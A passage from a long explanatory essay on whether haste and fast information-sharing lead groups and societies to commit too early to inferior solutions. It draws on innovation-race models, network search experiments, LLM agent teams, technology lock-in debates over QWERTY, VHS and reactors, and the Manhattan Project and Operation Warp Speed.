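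If both projects went ten times faster, nothing in the table would change, because the odds of finishing first would stay the same. Speeding up only the quick project would make it more tempting. But if the project for the better treatment took nine months instead of two years, it would be more profitable whatever the rival did. Tools that speed up the hardest work most could therefore make quick projects less tempting, even with the same rivals competing for the same prize.

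Doubling both prizes wouldn't help, because it would double every number in the table. Bryan and Lemus argue more generally that a policy has to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes generally reward the inventions that somebody made. According to a version of the abstract that Marginal Revolution (2017) reproduced, they can even leave society worse off than no policy would.

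Larger prizes may also attract more competitors. If the firm in the example had two rivals on the better treatment instead of one, it could expect 33 from joining them and 47 from the quick project. In *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020) describe how high payoffs in a crisis bring in more innovators and more innovation, but the added competition shifts effort towards less promising inventions that firms can finish sooner. They apply their model to Covid-19 research, where firms chose between vaccines and treatments, and between new compounds and repurposed ones.

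### When rivalry widens the search

Those extra innovators may also try things nobody else would. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2025) starts from the premise that competition between companies and scientists is the best way to experiment with new methods, but argues that systemic factors can still distort the direction of technology. Ten independent firms are unlikely to all misjudge the same approach, whereas a monopolist that misjudges it can keep it from being tried at all.

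Rivals can try fewer approaches than there are rivals, though. Suppose there are ten approaches to a problem and only one works. If ten firms each choose at random, they will cover about 6.5 approaches on average, which gives a 65 per cent chance that at least one firm picks the one that works. If all ten agree on the most promising approach, or copy whoever seems to be ahead, they cover only one.

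Secrecy also wastes effort. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, point out that firms benefit when competitors work in the wrong direction, so they don't disclose their dead ends and others repeat them. In the example, suppose that the first round fails and every firm then picks a new approach at random. The second round has a 69 per cent chance of success if each firm knows only about its own failure, and about a 95 per cent chance if they all share their failures.

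Hill and Stein argue that competition should lower quality under certain conditions. Researchers must agree about which projects are promising, or they won't crowd into the same ones. The penalty for losing must be large, and quality must depend more on steady work than on lucky breakthroughs. Research on protein structures fits all of these conditions well. But when people are searching for a new line of research, they often disagree about where to look, so extra competitors are more likely to spread out. A few more months of work may also add little to the quality of an idea.

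The harm from haste also depends on whether others can build on hurried work. Hill and Stein give the example of the ornithologist Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If he had rushed out a survey of half as many, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. By contrast, researchers usually have to redo a hurried protein structure from the beginning.

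Rivalry should therefore widen the search when competitors have different hunches, reveal their failures and can improve on one another's work. It should make them commit sooner when they chase the same prize and quality takes time to build or judge. Increasing returns then determine how long the results last. If users can switch easily, they can compare ten hurried versions, and the losers can come back with something better. But if each new user makes the leader more attractive to the next, one version may win before anyone has compared them.

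## Does sharing answers faster make a group stop searching?

A group may settle on a poor answer early even without rivalry or increasing returns. When people cooperate, share everything they find and can switch answers freely, each decent result that spreads still gives the others a reason to stop looking elsewhere.

Suppose two towns are choosing among the same eight possible bus services. Town A runs the old service, which scores 60. Town B has prepayment, all-door boarding and close stops, which scores 58. Each town adopts its neighbour's service if that scores higher. Otherwise it tries one change at random and keeps it if the score improves. If the towns share results at once, B copies A and gains two points, but both then stay at 60 because no single change improves the old service. If B works alone at first, it can reach 80 by spreading out its stops, and it has a one-in-three chance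 of picking that change at each try. A can then copy B. Sharing helps in both cases, but it helps far more if the towns wait a few rounds first.

### Landscapes with adjustable ruggedness

Researchers usually study this problem on an NK landscape, a kind of artificial problem that the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced. A solution consists of *N* yes-or-no choices, and each choice makes a contribution that depends on its own setting and the settings of *K* other choices. A computer draws the possible contributions at random between 0 and 1, and a solution's score is the average of its *N* contributions. Fontanari and Rodrigues (2015), in *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems*, give an example with *N* = 4 and *K* = 2, in which contributions of 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 make a score of 0.275. Changing one choice in this example alters three of the four contributions,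 so a change that raises one can easily lower the other two.

*K* controls how rugged the landscape is. When *K* is 0, the choices don't interact, there is one peak, and improving one choice at a time always reaches it. When every choice depends on all the others, the landscape has 2^*N*/(*N* + 1) peaks on average. That is two peaks for a problem the size of the bus town's and about 315 for one with twelve choices.

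### Fast networks lead early and lose later

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated agents searching for solutions on a moderately rugged NK landscape. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf, 2014) describes the model as having 100 agents, who can copy a better solution from a network neighbour or try changing one choice at random. Lazer and Friedman compared networks by their efficiency, meaning how few steps information needs to get from one agent to another. Groups in which every agent could see all the others had higher average scores early on, but groups whose members could see only a few neighbours did better in the long run.

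The two bus towns show why. In a fully connected group, the first decent answer reaches everyone almost immediately, and agents abandon approaches that could have led to better answers with more work. In a slow network, agents keep trying different approaches for longer, so some have time to improve theirs, and the best answer still reaches everyone eventually.

Fontanari and Rodrigues studied when slowing the spread of information helps a group search. In their model, an agent either copies one choice from the best performer it can see, with probability *p*, or changes one of its own choices at random. The search ends when any agent finds the highest peak, and they measured the group's effort by the total number of moves its members made. On a smooth landscape, groups of every size needed the fewest moves when every agent could see every other, because a higher score always meant that an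 agent was closer to the peak.

On a rugged landscape with 53 peaks, the result depended on group size. Groups of fewer than about ten still did best when everyone could see everyone else. Groups of about 20 to 2,000 agents with many links could do much worse than agents who never communicated, and cutting links helped these groups greatly. Groups in which everyone copied a single central agent did well up to about 30 members and then failed badly, probably because the central agent drew everyone towards whichever local peak it had reached. A small, fully connected team was the best arrangement when measured by total effort.

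The results also depended on *p*, the share of moves that are copies. In groups of 200, a moderate amount of copying reduced the effort needed to search, but past a certain threshold the group never found the highest peak. Near that threshold, long-range links could determine whether the group found it. A tool that speeds up copying and original attempts equally leaves *p* unchanged, but one that mostly makes it easier to find and reuse other people's answers raises it.

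Difficulty also limits the effect. Herrmann and colleagues reran Lazer and Friedman's model with 20 choices and every value of *K* from 0 to 19, using 100 random landscapes for each value and 100 runs on each landscape. At intermediate difficulty, at least one agent found the best solution more often when agents were arranged in a line than when they were fully connected. The gap shrank towards zero for very easy and very hard problems. Any group can solve an easy problem, and on the hardest ones agents learn almost nothing from a good answer about where a better one lies, so it hardly matters who sees it.

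### A run of bad luck

Sharing can also mislead a group that has only two options to compare. In a 2007 version of the bandit problem by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, scientists choose between two theories without knowing which is slightly better. In each round, they work with the theory they currently think is better, then revise their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities took longer to agree but agreed on the better theory more often.

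In a simplified example, everyone knows that an old method works half the time. A new one works 51 per cent of the time, but nobody knows that yet. Ten scientists each try the new method ten times and drop it if it has failed in most of the trials they know about. If they pool their results, there is a 38 per cent chance that all ten drop it together, leaving nobody to discover the mistake. If they see only their own results, each has a 35 per cent chance of dropping it, but the chance that all ten do is about one in 34,000. Somebody will almost certainly keep testing the new method, and the others can return to it once the evidence builds up.

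Zollman called this transient diversity, meaning that people try different approaches for long enough to test the options and then come to agree. The agreement matters as well as the variety, because if scientists never pooled their results, about a third of them would keep using the worse method indefinitely.

In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested the model under other settings and found that sparse communication helped only in a limited range of hard problems, where the community is small, the theories are nearly equal and each round produces little data. In the example, the chance that all ten pooling scientists drop the new method falls from 38 per cent to under 2 per cent if the method works 60 per cent of the time, and to about 2 per cent if it works 51 per cent of the time but each scientist runs a thousand trials. Outside the hard range, communication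 mostly gets people to the right answer sooner, and Rosenstock and her colleagues concluded that advising scientists to communicate less would be a mistake. Tools that make trials cheaper should reduce the range of problems where sharing does harm, provided that scientists collect the extra data before they choose.

### What happened when people played

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite of Lazer and Friedman in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), which reports 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16 people. Players had 15 rounds to find oil on a desert map and could see where their network neighbours had drilled and how much they had earned. Mason and Watts tested eight networks on maps designed to reward exploration, which should have favoured networks that spread information slowly. But players in networks with shorter paths, where information spreads faster,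 earned more on average. The networks did not differ significantly in how often somebody found the best spot.

Mason and Watts blamed the conflict on the earlier simulations' unrealistic assumption about behaviour. Herrmann and colleagues suspect the map was too easy or too hard for the network to affect whether anyone found the best spot. Fifteen rounds may also have been too few for a slow network's late advantage to appear.

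The most useful explanation comes from Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*. They simulated 100 agents for 200 rounds across ten networks, on problems where each solution combined 15 choices. In each round, an agent looked at a few others and considered either the best solution among them or the most common one. The agent adopted that solution only if it was better than its current one, and otherwise tried changing one choice. When agents copied the best solution, slow networks performed better, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, but when they copied the most common one, fast networks performed better, as in Mason and Watts's experiments.

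Copying the best already spreads answers quickly, so the group doesn't need the extra speed of a fast network. Copying the majority spreads answers more slowly. Early on, the most common answer in a small sample is often no better than an agent's own, so the agent keeps experimenting. Good answers then spread as they become common, and a fast network helps. On rugged landscapes, agents who looked at just three others and copied the majority scored highest, beating agents who never copied anyone and, in every network, agents who copied the best.

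Barkoczi and Galesic did not know which rule the players in the oil game had followed, so their account shows how the two results could both be right but doesn't prove that this is what happened. A later paper, *Copy or collaborate?*, shows that the conflict can also arise from whether people copy finished answers or work on them together. Still, the copying rule fits another experiment well. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020), Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on difficult statistical modelling problems and adopted only solutions that scored better than their own. They report that slow networks beat fast ones in every competition, both on the best solution found and on the average.

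A 2016 experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd used a task closer to invention, where people build new things from old discoveries. Players in groups of six combined ingredients to make more powerful ones. Moser and Smaldino (2023) explain in *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* that the useful combinations lay along two separate paths, and players could make the most powerful ingredient only by combining the final products of both. In some groups, all six players saw one another's discoveries after each round. Other groups worked in three pairs, and the pairs exchanged members twice, according to *Collective minds*. Only groups that worked in pairs completed both paths and combined their final products. When everyone saw the first successes on one path, the whole group tended to follow it.

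Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021) simulated the same task in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* and found that fully connected groups took about 65 per cent longer to combine the two paths than groups of the same size with random partial connections. But no type of network was best under all conditions, and the networks most divided into clusters could spread a discovery more slowly and were more likely to lose it. Moser and Smaldino found that less connected groups finished sooner but with a wider gap between the best and worst performers, because keeping several approaches going means that some people use inferior ones.

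### Taking breaks from each other

A group that needs to work separately first and share later could alternate between the two without redesigning its network. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) tested this in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*. Groups of three worked on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. Each group was randomly assigned to one of three conditions, in which members saw one another's solutions constantly, intermittently or never.

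Groups with no contact often found the best route, but their average route was worse than that of groups in constant contact. Constant contact made it less likely that anyone would find the best route. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as groups with no contact, and their average route was about as good as that of groups in constant contact. Solutions improved most when people saw one another's work after a period apart.

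Bernstein and colleagues also found that letting people save and reload their best solution raised the average but reduced exploration, much as constant contact did. People can evidently settle too early on their own past work as well as on someone else's, and software that always opens with the best version so far may encourage this.

Separation can also help when it comes only at the start, rather than alternating with contact. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) cites work by Almaatouq and colleagues in which networks that gradually became denser could outperform any fixed network, because people explored independently first and pooled their findings later. The advantage of a slow network may therefore come mainly from the delay it causes. A society with very fast communications could still get that advantage by deliberately waiting to compare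 results.

### From a group of sixteen to a society

These experiments can establish cause and effect because the researchers assigned people to networks and gave them the same problem. They show that free sharing can reduce the chance of finding the best answer even when there is no penalty for switching answers and nobody gains by finishing first. They can't show how large the effect is in a whole society, or even whether sharing helps or harms there. In Fontanari and Rodrigues's model, connecting everyone to everyone else helped groups of fewer than ten and harmed much larger groups working on the same problem. Experiments with three or sixteen people can't rule out a similar reversal among millions.

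The players also knew how good each answer was as soon as they tried it. Societies usually don't, which could make copying success more dangerous. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who could judge theories only by the data they had collected. The simulated scientists consistently overestimated their own theories. When they preferred to copy theories that looked successful, they discarded poor ones efficiently but explored a narrower range and failed to find better ones. The gap between how good theories looked and how good they were was wider for more complex problems.

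A short game also leaves out the loss of knowledge over generations. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a BaYaka population in Congo whose members collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, although no individual knew them all. Full connection makes a group less likely to lose such knowledge but eliminates variety, while under extreme fragmentation small groups can forget what they once knew. A society may therefore do best with less separation than a group that only has to solve one puzzle.

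Direct evidence about whole societies is scarce. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2022) points out that the archaeological record contains a great deal of cultural change but little evidence of how people shared knowledge. Researchers can observe social ties among living hunter-gatherers, but these groups' cultures tend to change little. Historians who credit political fragmentation with encouraging innovation have a similar problem, because they can't rerun history with different borders.

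### Teams of language models

Researchers can rerun a group of AI agents as often as they like and record every proposal. In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text, to find a formula that fits scientific data. The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 100 problems. Each agent saw the names and meanings of the variables and five rows of data.

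Every arrangement had 50 attempts per problem. Five agents made ten attempts each, either without contact or in one of three networks. In the ring, each agent saw the latest proposal of the agent before it. In the star, four agents exchanged proposals with a central one. In the complete network, every agent saw all the proposals from the previous round. The researchers also tested two other arrangements, one that gave all 50 attempts to a single agent and one that divided them among ten agents without contact.

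For each arrangement, they picked the formula from all the rounds with the best fit to the training data, then scored it by its error on separate data. Each extra point means an error ten times smaller, and a score of about 0 means the formula did no better than always guessing the average.

| Arrangement | Distinct formulas per problem (median) | Mean score relative to five agents without contact |
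|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2 | −0.43 |
| Five in a ring | 2 | −0.33 |
| Five in a star | 5 | +0.03 |
| Five, all connected | 7 | +0.10 |
| Five without contact | 8.5 | 0 |
| Ten without contact | 15.5 | +0.26 |

The clearest gain came from dividing the attempts among more independent agents. Ten agents did better than one on 86 of the 100 problems and worse on 11. The mean gain was 0.70, but the median was only 0.11, and ten agents beat guessing the average on only 38 problems. Agents connected in a ring did worse than agents with no contact, but the results for the star and the complete network were too uncertain to show whether contact helped or hurt. With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the ring again did worse on average over 41 problems, although about half of those comparisons were ties.

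The ring's poor result is surprising, because its few links should have slowed the spread of proposals. But its agents took turns, so a proposal could pass through the whole ring in a single round, whereas agents in the complete network saw only the previous round's proposals. Shi and colleagues caution that their networks differed in timing as well as in who saw whose proposals, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The agents also received no scores for their own or one another's formulas, so they couldn't simply copy the best answer, as Lazer and Friedman's agents did. This makes the experiment a poor test of Lazer and Friedman's model.

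The comparison also depended on how each team's final answer was chosen. When the researchers picked the best-fitting formula from the last round only, rather than from all rounds, the complete network went from 0.10 ahead of the independent agents to 0.75 behind. Its teams had found good formulas earlier but were less likely than the independent agents to still have formulas that good in the last round. Keeping a record of earlier proposals therefore avoided much of the apparent harm of communication.

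Shi and colleagues found no clear evidence that contact does harm by reducing variety, even though the table shows that the ring produced the fewest distinct formulas of any five-agent team and had the worst score. After seeing the main results, they checked whether a team that lost more variety on a problem also lost more accuracy on it. The correlation was −0.02 for the ring, 0.26 for the star and 0.08 for the complete network, where 1 would be a perfect match. They had decided to continue only if all three were clearly positive, so they stopped. They later ran a further test anyway, which they recorded as a departure from their plan, and it didn't support the explanation either.

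The diversity explanation remains possible because the results did not meet the study's strict criterion for rejecting it. The number of distinct formulas may be a poor measure of useful variety, since a team with eight wrong formulas is no closer to the right one than a team with two. Individual agents were very repetitive even without contact. In about four cases out of five, an agent gave formulas of the same form in at least 80 per cent of its attempts. The independent teams' variety came mostly from several agents each repeating something different.

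## Have technologies locked in at inferior designs?

Simulations and group experiments show that early commitment can shut out better answers. Whether this has happened on a large scale is a historical question, and economists have argued over the same few technologies since the 1980s. Judging each case requires knowing which alternatives existed, how quickly one of them won, and whether anyone could have known that another was better. Whether speed was to blame is a separate question, because the best available technology can win quickly and a poor one can take decades to push out its rivals.

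### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867 and spent the next six years rearranging the keys. According to David, Sholes wanted to stop the metal typebars from jamming when a typist struck them in quick succession, though some historians think the layout was instead shaped by the needs of telegraph operators. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, but sales were so poor that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s.

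Buyers soon had plenty of alternatives. Some new typewriters had no typebars to jam, and two successful models came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and over the next decade the main makers of rival machines began to offer it too.

David traces the change to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. As more typists learned QWERTY, offices had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave more typists a reason to learn it, much as in Arthur's model of increasing returns. Manufacturers switched to the layout typists knew because rearranging keys was cheap and retraining typists was not. David concludes that competition drove the industry "prematurely into standardization on the *wrong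 system*".

Calling QWERTY the wrong system requires evidence that another was better, and most of that evidence concerns a keyboard layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. In 1944 the US Navy retrained fourteen typists on it, and according to *The Dvorak Keyboard* they needed an average of 52 hours to regain their old speed. David repeats the Navy's claim that the extra output repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. If those were eight-hour days, making up 52 hours in that time would require a gain in output of about 65 per cent.

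Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing tests and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The Navy compared groups that were not alike and measured their progress differently. It measured the Dvorak typists from their first day to their last, but the QWERTY typists from the average of their first four days to the average of their last four, which hid some of their improvement. Dvorak himself was also the Navy's expert on time-and-motion studies.

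A better-designed test followed in 1956, when the US government's General Services Administration asked Earle Strong whether its typists should switch to Dvorak. *Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that the typists he retrained took 100 hours to regain their old speed. Strong then gave a matched group of QWERTY typists extra speed training while the Dvorak group continued, and found no advantage for Dvorak. He may not have been neutral either. An online discussion, *Dvorak keyboard*, quotes a 1949 letter suggesting that he already opposed the change, although a forum post is weak evidence. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that later research showed little or no benefit.

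Beginners might gain more, since they have no old habits to unlearn. Time magazine reported that Chicago schoolchildren learned twice as fast on Dvorak's layout, but a school demonstration is weaker evidence than a test with matched groups. Even a real advantage could be too small to justify switching. If Dvorak's layout made people 5 per cent faster, a typist who spent 100 hours retraining would need to type for 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to save that much time.

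The speed of adoption explains little about why QWERTY prevailed over Dvorak's layout. QWERTY took about twenty years to become the standard, and Dvorak's layout appeared nearly forty years later, so even a somewhat slower market would have settled on a standard before Dvorak's existed. Haste is a more plausible explanation for the loss of the Ideal keyboard, which was on sale at the time. But as evidence that the Ideal was better, David cites only the words its home row can spell, not a typing test.

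### When does a bad outcome count as a mistake?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees. First-degree path dependence leaves nobody worse off. The council in the bus town might build a depot on the north side that stays there for decades, when the south side would have served equally well. In second-degree path dependence, people regret a choice that was the best they could make at the time. The council might buy single-door buses before an unforeseeable invention makes all-door boarding far cheaper. Third-degree path dependence requires an avoidable error. The council might have bought the single-door buses despite good evidence for the other kind, or it might keep them today although the gains from replacing them would exceed all the costs.

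Liebowitz and Margolis count an error as a market failure only if it was avoidable, because no real institution could avoid every error that comes from ignorance. They also expect avoidable errors to be rare, since anyone who sees a better option can profit by promoting it.

In the earlier example, everyone chose technology A because it was worth 10 to the first adopter and B was worth only 5, although B gained 3 with each adoption and would have overtaken A if people had adopted it. If a company owns B and knows how it will improve, it can pay the first adopter slightly more than 5 to choose B, and the second slightly more than 2. B is then worth 11 to the third adopter, who chooses it without being paid. A's owner could offer discounts too, but ten adopters get a total of 185 from B and only 145 from A, so B's owner can afford to outbid A's. This works only if someone owns the better technology,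 foresees its improvement and has the money to wait for it.

Home video recorders fit this account well. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that VHS and Sony's Betamax were technically very similar, although many people believe Betamax was better and lost through bad luck. They note that reviews in *Consumer Reports* rated VHS's picture higher twice, Betamax's once, and neither once. The main difference was the larger VHS cassette, which held more tape. Betamax went on sale in 1975 with one-hour tapes, and by the time VHS reached American shops in 1977, it could record for four hours against Betamax's two. Buyers could see the difference in playing time before they paid, and VHS was outselling Betamax in America within months, despite Betamax's two-year lead. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

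### David's reply

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, objected that this classification makes serious lock-in rare by definition, because sensible people would already have made any change that left everyone better off after all the costs of organising it. He argued that the cost of escape is part of the harm, and that a different early choice might have avoided it. In his view, much of what people call progress is the deferred cost of "regrettable decisions made in haste to be remedied at leisure".

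His example was the millennium bug, which arose because programmers had stored years as two digits. *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999) put the likely repair bill at $300 billion. Paying it made sense once the programs were in use, but the original shortcut still had a cost. That cost doesn't prove the shortcut was a mistake, because computer memory was expensive when programmers started using two-digit years.

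David also rejected a test proposed by the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not adopted a better keyboard if one existed. David called this circular, because it assumes that markets correct their mistakes and then treats the lack of a correction as proof that there was no mistake. McCloskey's question is fairer than he allowed, since such a company would keep much of the gain. David gave a better answer in his 1985 article, where he argued that employers have little reason to pay for a skill that typists can take to another job. Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, still found his response to the critics weak.

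Liebowitz and Margolis are right that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision. But their standard can hide the effects of haste, because what people know when they commit depends partly on how long they wait and how much they spend on trials. A society that always committed before seeing any trial results would make no avoidable errors by this definition, however poor its choices turned out.

Liebowitz and Margolis use the term "hypothetical path dependence" for the possibility that people could have learned more by spending more on research. They mention the claim that electric cars might have beaten petrol ones if engineers had spent the twentieth century improving batteries. They say nobody can prove or refute that, because nobody knows what the research would have found. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about any one technology, but a society can decide how long to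 keep testing without knowing what it will discover. It only needs to judge whether the likely benefit is worth the wait. David accordingly wanted governments to keep options open for longer rather than choose the winning technology themselves.

### The light-water reactor

Nuclear power is a more plausible example of premature commitment than the keyboard, because buyers ordered dozens of reactors before they had much experience of running them. Most reactors need a moderator, which slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction, and all need a coolant to carry away heat. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* lists graphite, ordinary water and heavy water as the main moderators. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water but costs far more. Operating reactors use ordinary water, heavy water or a gas as coolant. The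 light-water reactor uses ordinary water as both moderator and coolant.

Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, but light water reactors came to dominate instead. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes this to increasing returns and a head start. The US Navy had developed light water heavily for submarines, so the design was well ahead when a civilian market appeared and entrenched by the time others were ready to compete.

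The first large American civilian nuclear plant opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with a light-water reactor that the Navy's team had developed at government expense. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* describes how commercial firms then enlarged the Navy's design. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices and lost money on them to build up a market.

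Orders then came quickly. American utilities bought all of the country's commercial nuclear plants between 1963 and 1975, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* counts 22 reactors in operation in 1970 and more than 50 under construction. Utilities had committed to more than two new reactors for every one they could observe in operation. A plant takes years to build and is meant to run for decades, so buyers could not have learned its full cost before the ordering boom ended.

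It is much less certain whether they chose an inferior design. Cowan writes that experts considered light water inferior to other technologies, but the Department of Energy study describes it more favourably. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's programme, also tried heavy-water, sodium-graphite and organic-moderated reactors, as well as fast breeders, which make more fuel than they use. Light water proved the most economical and reliable in experiments and demonstration plants. The commission concentrated on it only after the alternatives failed in a second round of demonstrations.

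Britain and France spent fifteen years trying to make gas-cooled graphite reactors the world standard, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. The last sale was in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered them. Only Canada's heavy-water design remained as a potential competitor to light-water reactors.

These trials gave the alternatives a chance, but probably not an equal one. The Navy had already paid to find and fix many of light water's early faults, so the demonstrations compared a fairly mature design with younger ones. An early run of poor results can also make a careful planner abandon a good technology, as in the bandit problem. But Canada's reactors worked commercially for decades without proving clearly superior. The evidence for early commitment is therefore much stronger than the evidence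 that a better reactor lost.

Haste contributed indirectly to the choice of reactor design. The Navy was in a hurry to power submarines, which need compact reactors, and civilian buyers adopted its design even though power stations on land have room for larger ones.

### Two crash programmes that searched widely

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, went much faster than any of these industries and tried several approaches at once. The bomb needed either uranium rich in the rare isotope uranium-235 or plutonium, which forms in reactors. In 1942 the project's leaders had five promising ways to make one or the other, but nobody knew which would work on an industrial scale. Three would separate uranium, with centrifuges, with magnets or by passing a gas through porous barriers. The other two would make plutonium in a reactor moderated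 by graphite or by heavy water.

The Manhattan Project's leaders dropped centrifuges late in 1942, kept heavy water as a reserve and built plants for the other three methods. In 1944 they added a fourth plant, which separated uranium by heating it as a liquid under pressure. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.9 billion, including about $512 million for the gas plant, $478 million for the magnetic plant, $390 million for the graphite reactors and their associated works, and $16 million for the liquid plant. The three uranium plants turned out to work best in sequence, with each enriching the material further before passing it on. If the leaders had tried only to find the single best method, they would have missed that combination.

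Parallel work on the bomb itself was just as useful. The scientists at Los Alamos first planned to fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 they measured plutonium from a reactor and found that it would start reacting too early for this to work. Since 1943, a small group had been studying implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. The laboratory reorganised around this approach and tested it successfully in July 1945. If nobody had been working on implosion, the laboratory would have had to start that work before it could use the reactors' plutonium in a bomb.

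The project searched far less widely over its aims than over its designs. Its scientists could use measurements to work out whether a design would explode, but not to decide whether they should keep building a bomb. Many had joined because they feared a German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left late in 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

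Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020 to produce Covid-19 vaccines, used a similar portfolio. It backed six vaccines made by three general methods, called platforms. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used messenger RNA, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used harmless viruses to deliver genetic instructions, and Novavax and Sanofi-GSK used manufactured proteins. The government had committed more than $10 billion to them by the end of 2020. Moderna received about $2.5 billion for development and the first 100 million doses, and Novavax received $1.6 billion. Pfizer took no development money but had an advance order worth $1.95 billion. Companies could start large-scale production before trial results came in because the government bore much of the cost of failure.

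Spreading the money over several platforms matters because vaccines on the same platform can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of six vaccines has a 40 per cent chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one works. If all six use the same platform and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 40 per cent. If they are split evenly across three independent platforms, and the two vaccines on each platform succeed or fail together, the chance is 78 per cent.

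The two messenger RNA vaccines received emergency authorisation in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Johnson & Johnson's followed in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. The other two never received US authorisation. The government could not have predicted this order, and no company had brought a messenger RNA vaccine to market before. If the government had backed only the more familiar protein vaccines, Americans might have waited much longer for a vaccine.

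Both programmes combined parallel funding with a clear and fairly quick test. Their funders paid for several attempts and needed only one to succeed, so the teams did not have to abandon slower approaches to avoid losing a race. Regulators had announced that a vaccine should prevent at least 50 per cent of cases, and trials with tens of thousands of volunteers could measure that within months. The reactor programme also had parallel funding, but no trial lasting a few months could show what a power station would cost over several decades.

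Even the vaccine trials could miss rare side effects. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in roughly three of every million recipients. About 22,000 people got the vaccine in its main trial, so there was only about a 7 per cent chance that even one of them would develop the disorder. Doctors recognised the problem after millions of doses, and in 2022 regulators restricted the vaccine's use. The restriction did little harm because Americans had other vaccines to choose from. A broad search can therefore still help after people have committed to a solution, because it leaves them with alternatives.

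| Case | Alternatives | Time to a result | Could people have known of a better option? | Role of haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Ideal and other layouts; Dvorak only from 1932 | About 20 years | Doubtful, since the tests conflict | Small |
| VHS | Betamax and several failed formats | About 7 years | No good evidence that one existed | Small |
| Light-water reactor | Gas, heavy-water, sodium and organic designs | About 18 years after Shippingport | Not before utilities had placed their orders | Substantial but indirect |
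| Manhattan Project | Six ways to make bomb fuel, two bomb designs | About 3 years | Yes, through physical tests | Encouraged parallel work |
| Operation Warp Speed | Six vaccines on three platforms | 7 months to first authorisation | Yes for protection, no for very rare harms | Encouraged parallel work |

### Famous cases are a selected sample

In these five cases, the fastest programmes searched most deliberately, whereas a simple version of the entrenchment view predicts the opposite. But the cases are not a random sample. Economists made QWERTY famous because it seemed to be a mistake, and people remember the Manhattan Project and Warp Speed because they succeeded. Crash programmes that funded several approaches, all of which failed, attract far less attention.

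The well-known examples are also a biased sample, because a poor standard that was replaced after ten years rarely gets into a textbook. David described keyboards and railway gauges as useful illustrations rather than typical cases, because most technical systems face disruption more often. Even if only one standard in a hundred became stuck at an inferior design, a thousand standards would still supply ten examples. To estimate how often lock-in happens, researchers would have to list technologies before knowing how they turned out, then record which alternatives people tried, how long they tested them and what it later cost to switch.

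## Have institutions been fixed too early, or improved by rapid change?

Institutions are a society's lasting rules, such as its constitution, its property laws and the way it organises its farms. Individuals can't choose their own constitution, so institutions tend to change for many people at once. Many political scientists think these changes come mostly in short bursts, which makes institutions an obvious place to look for solutions that were fixed too early.

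### Critical junctures

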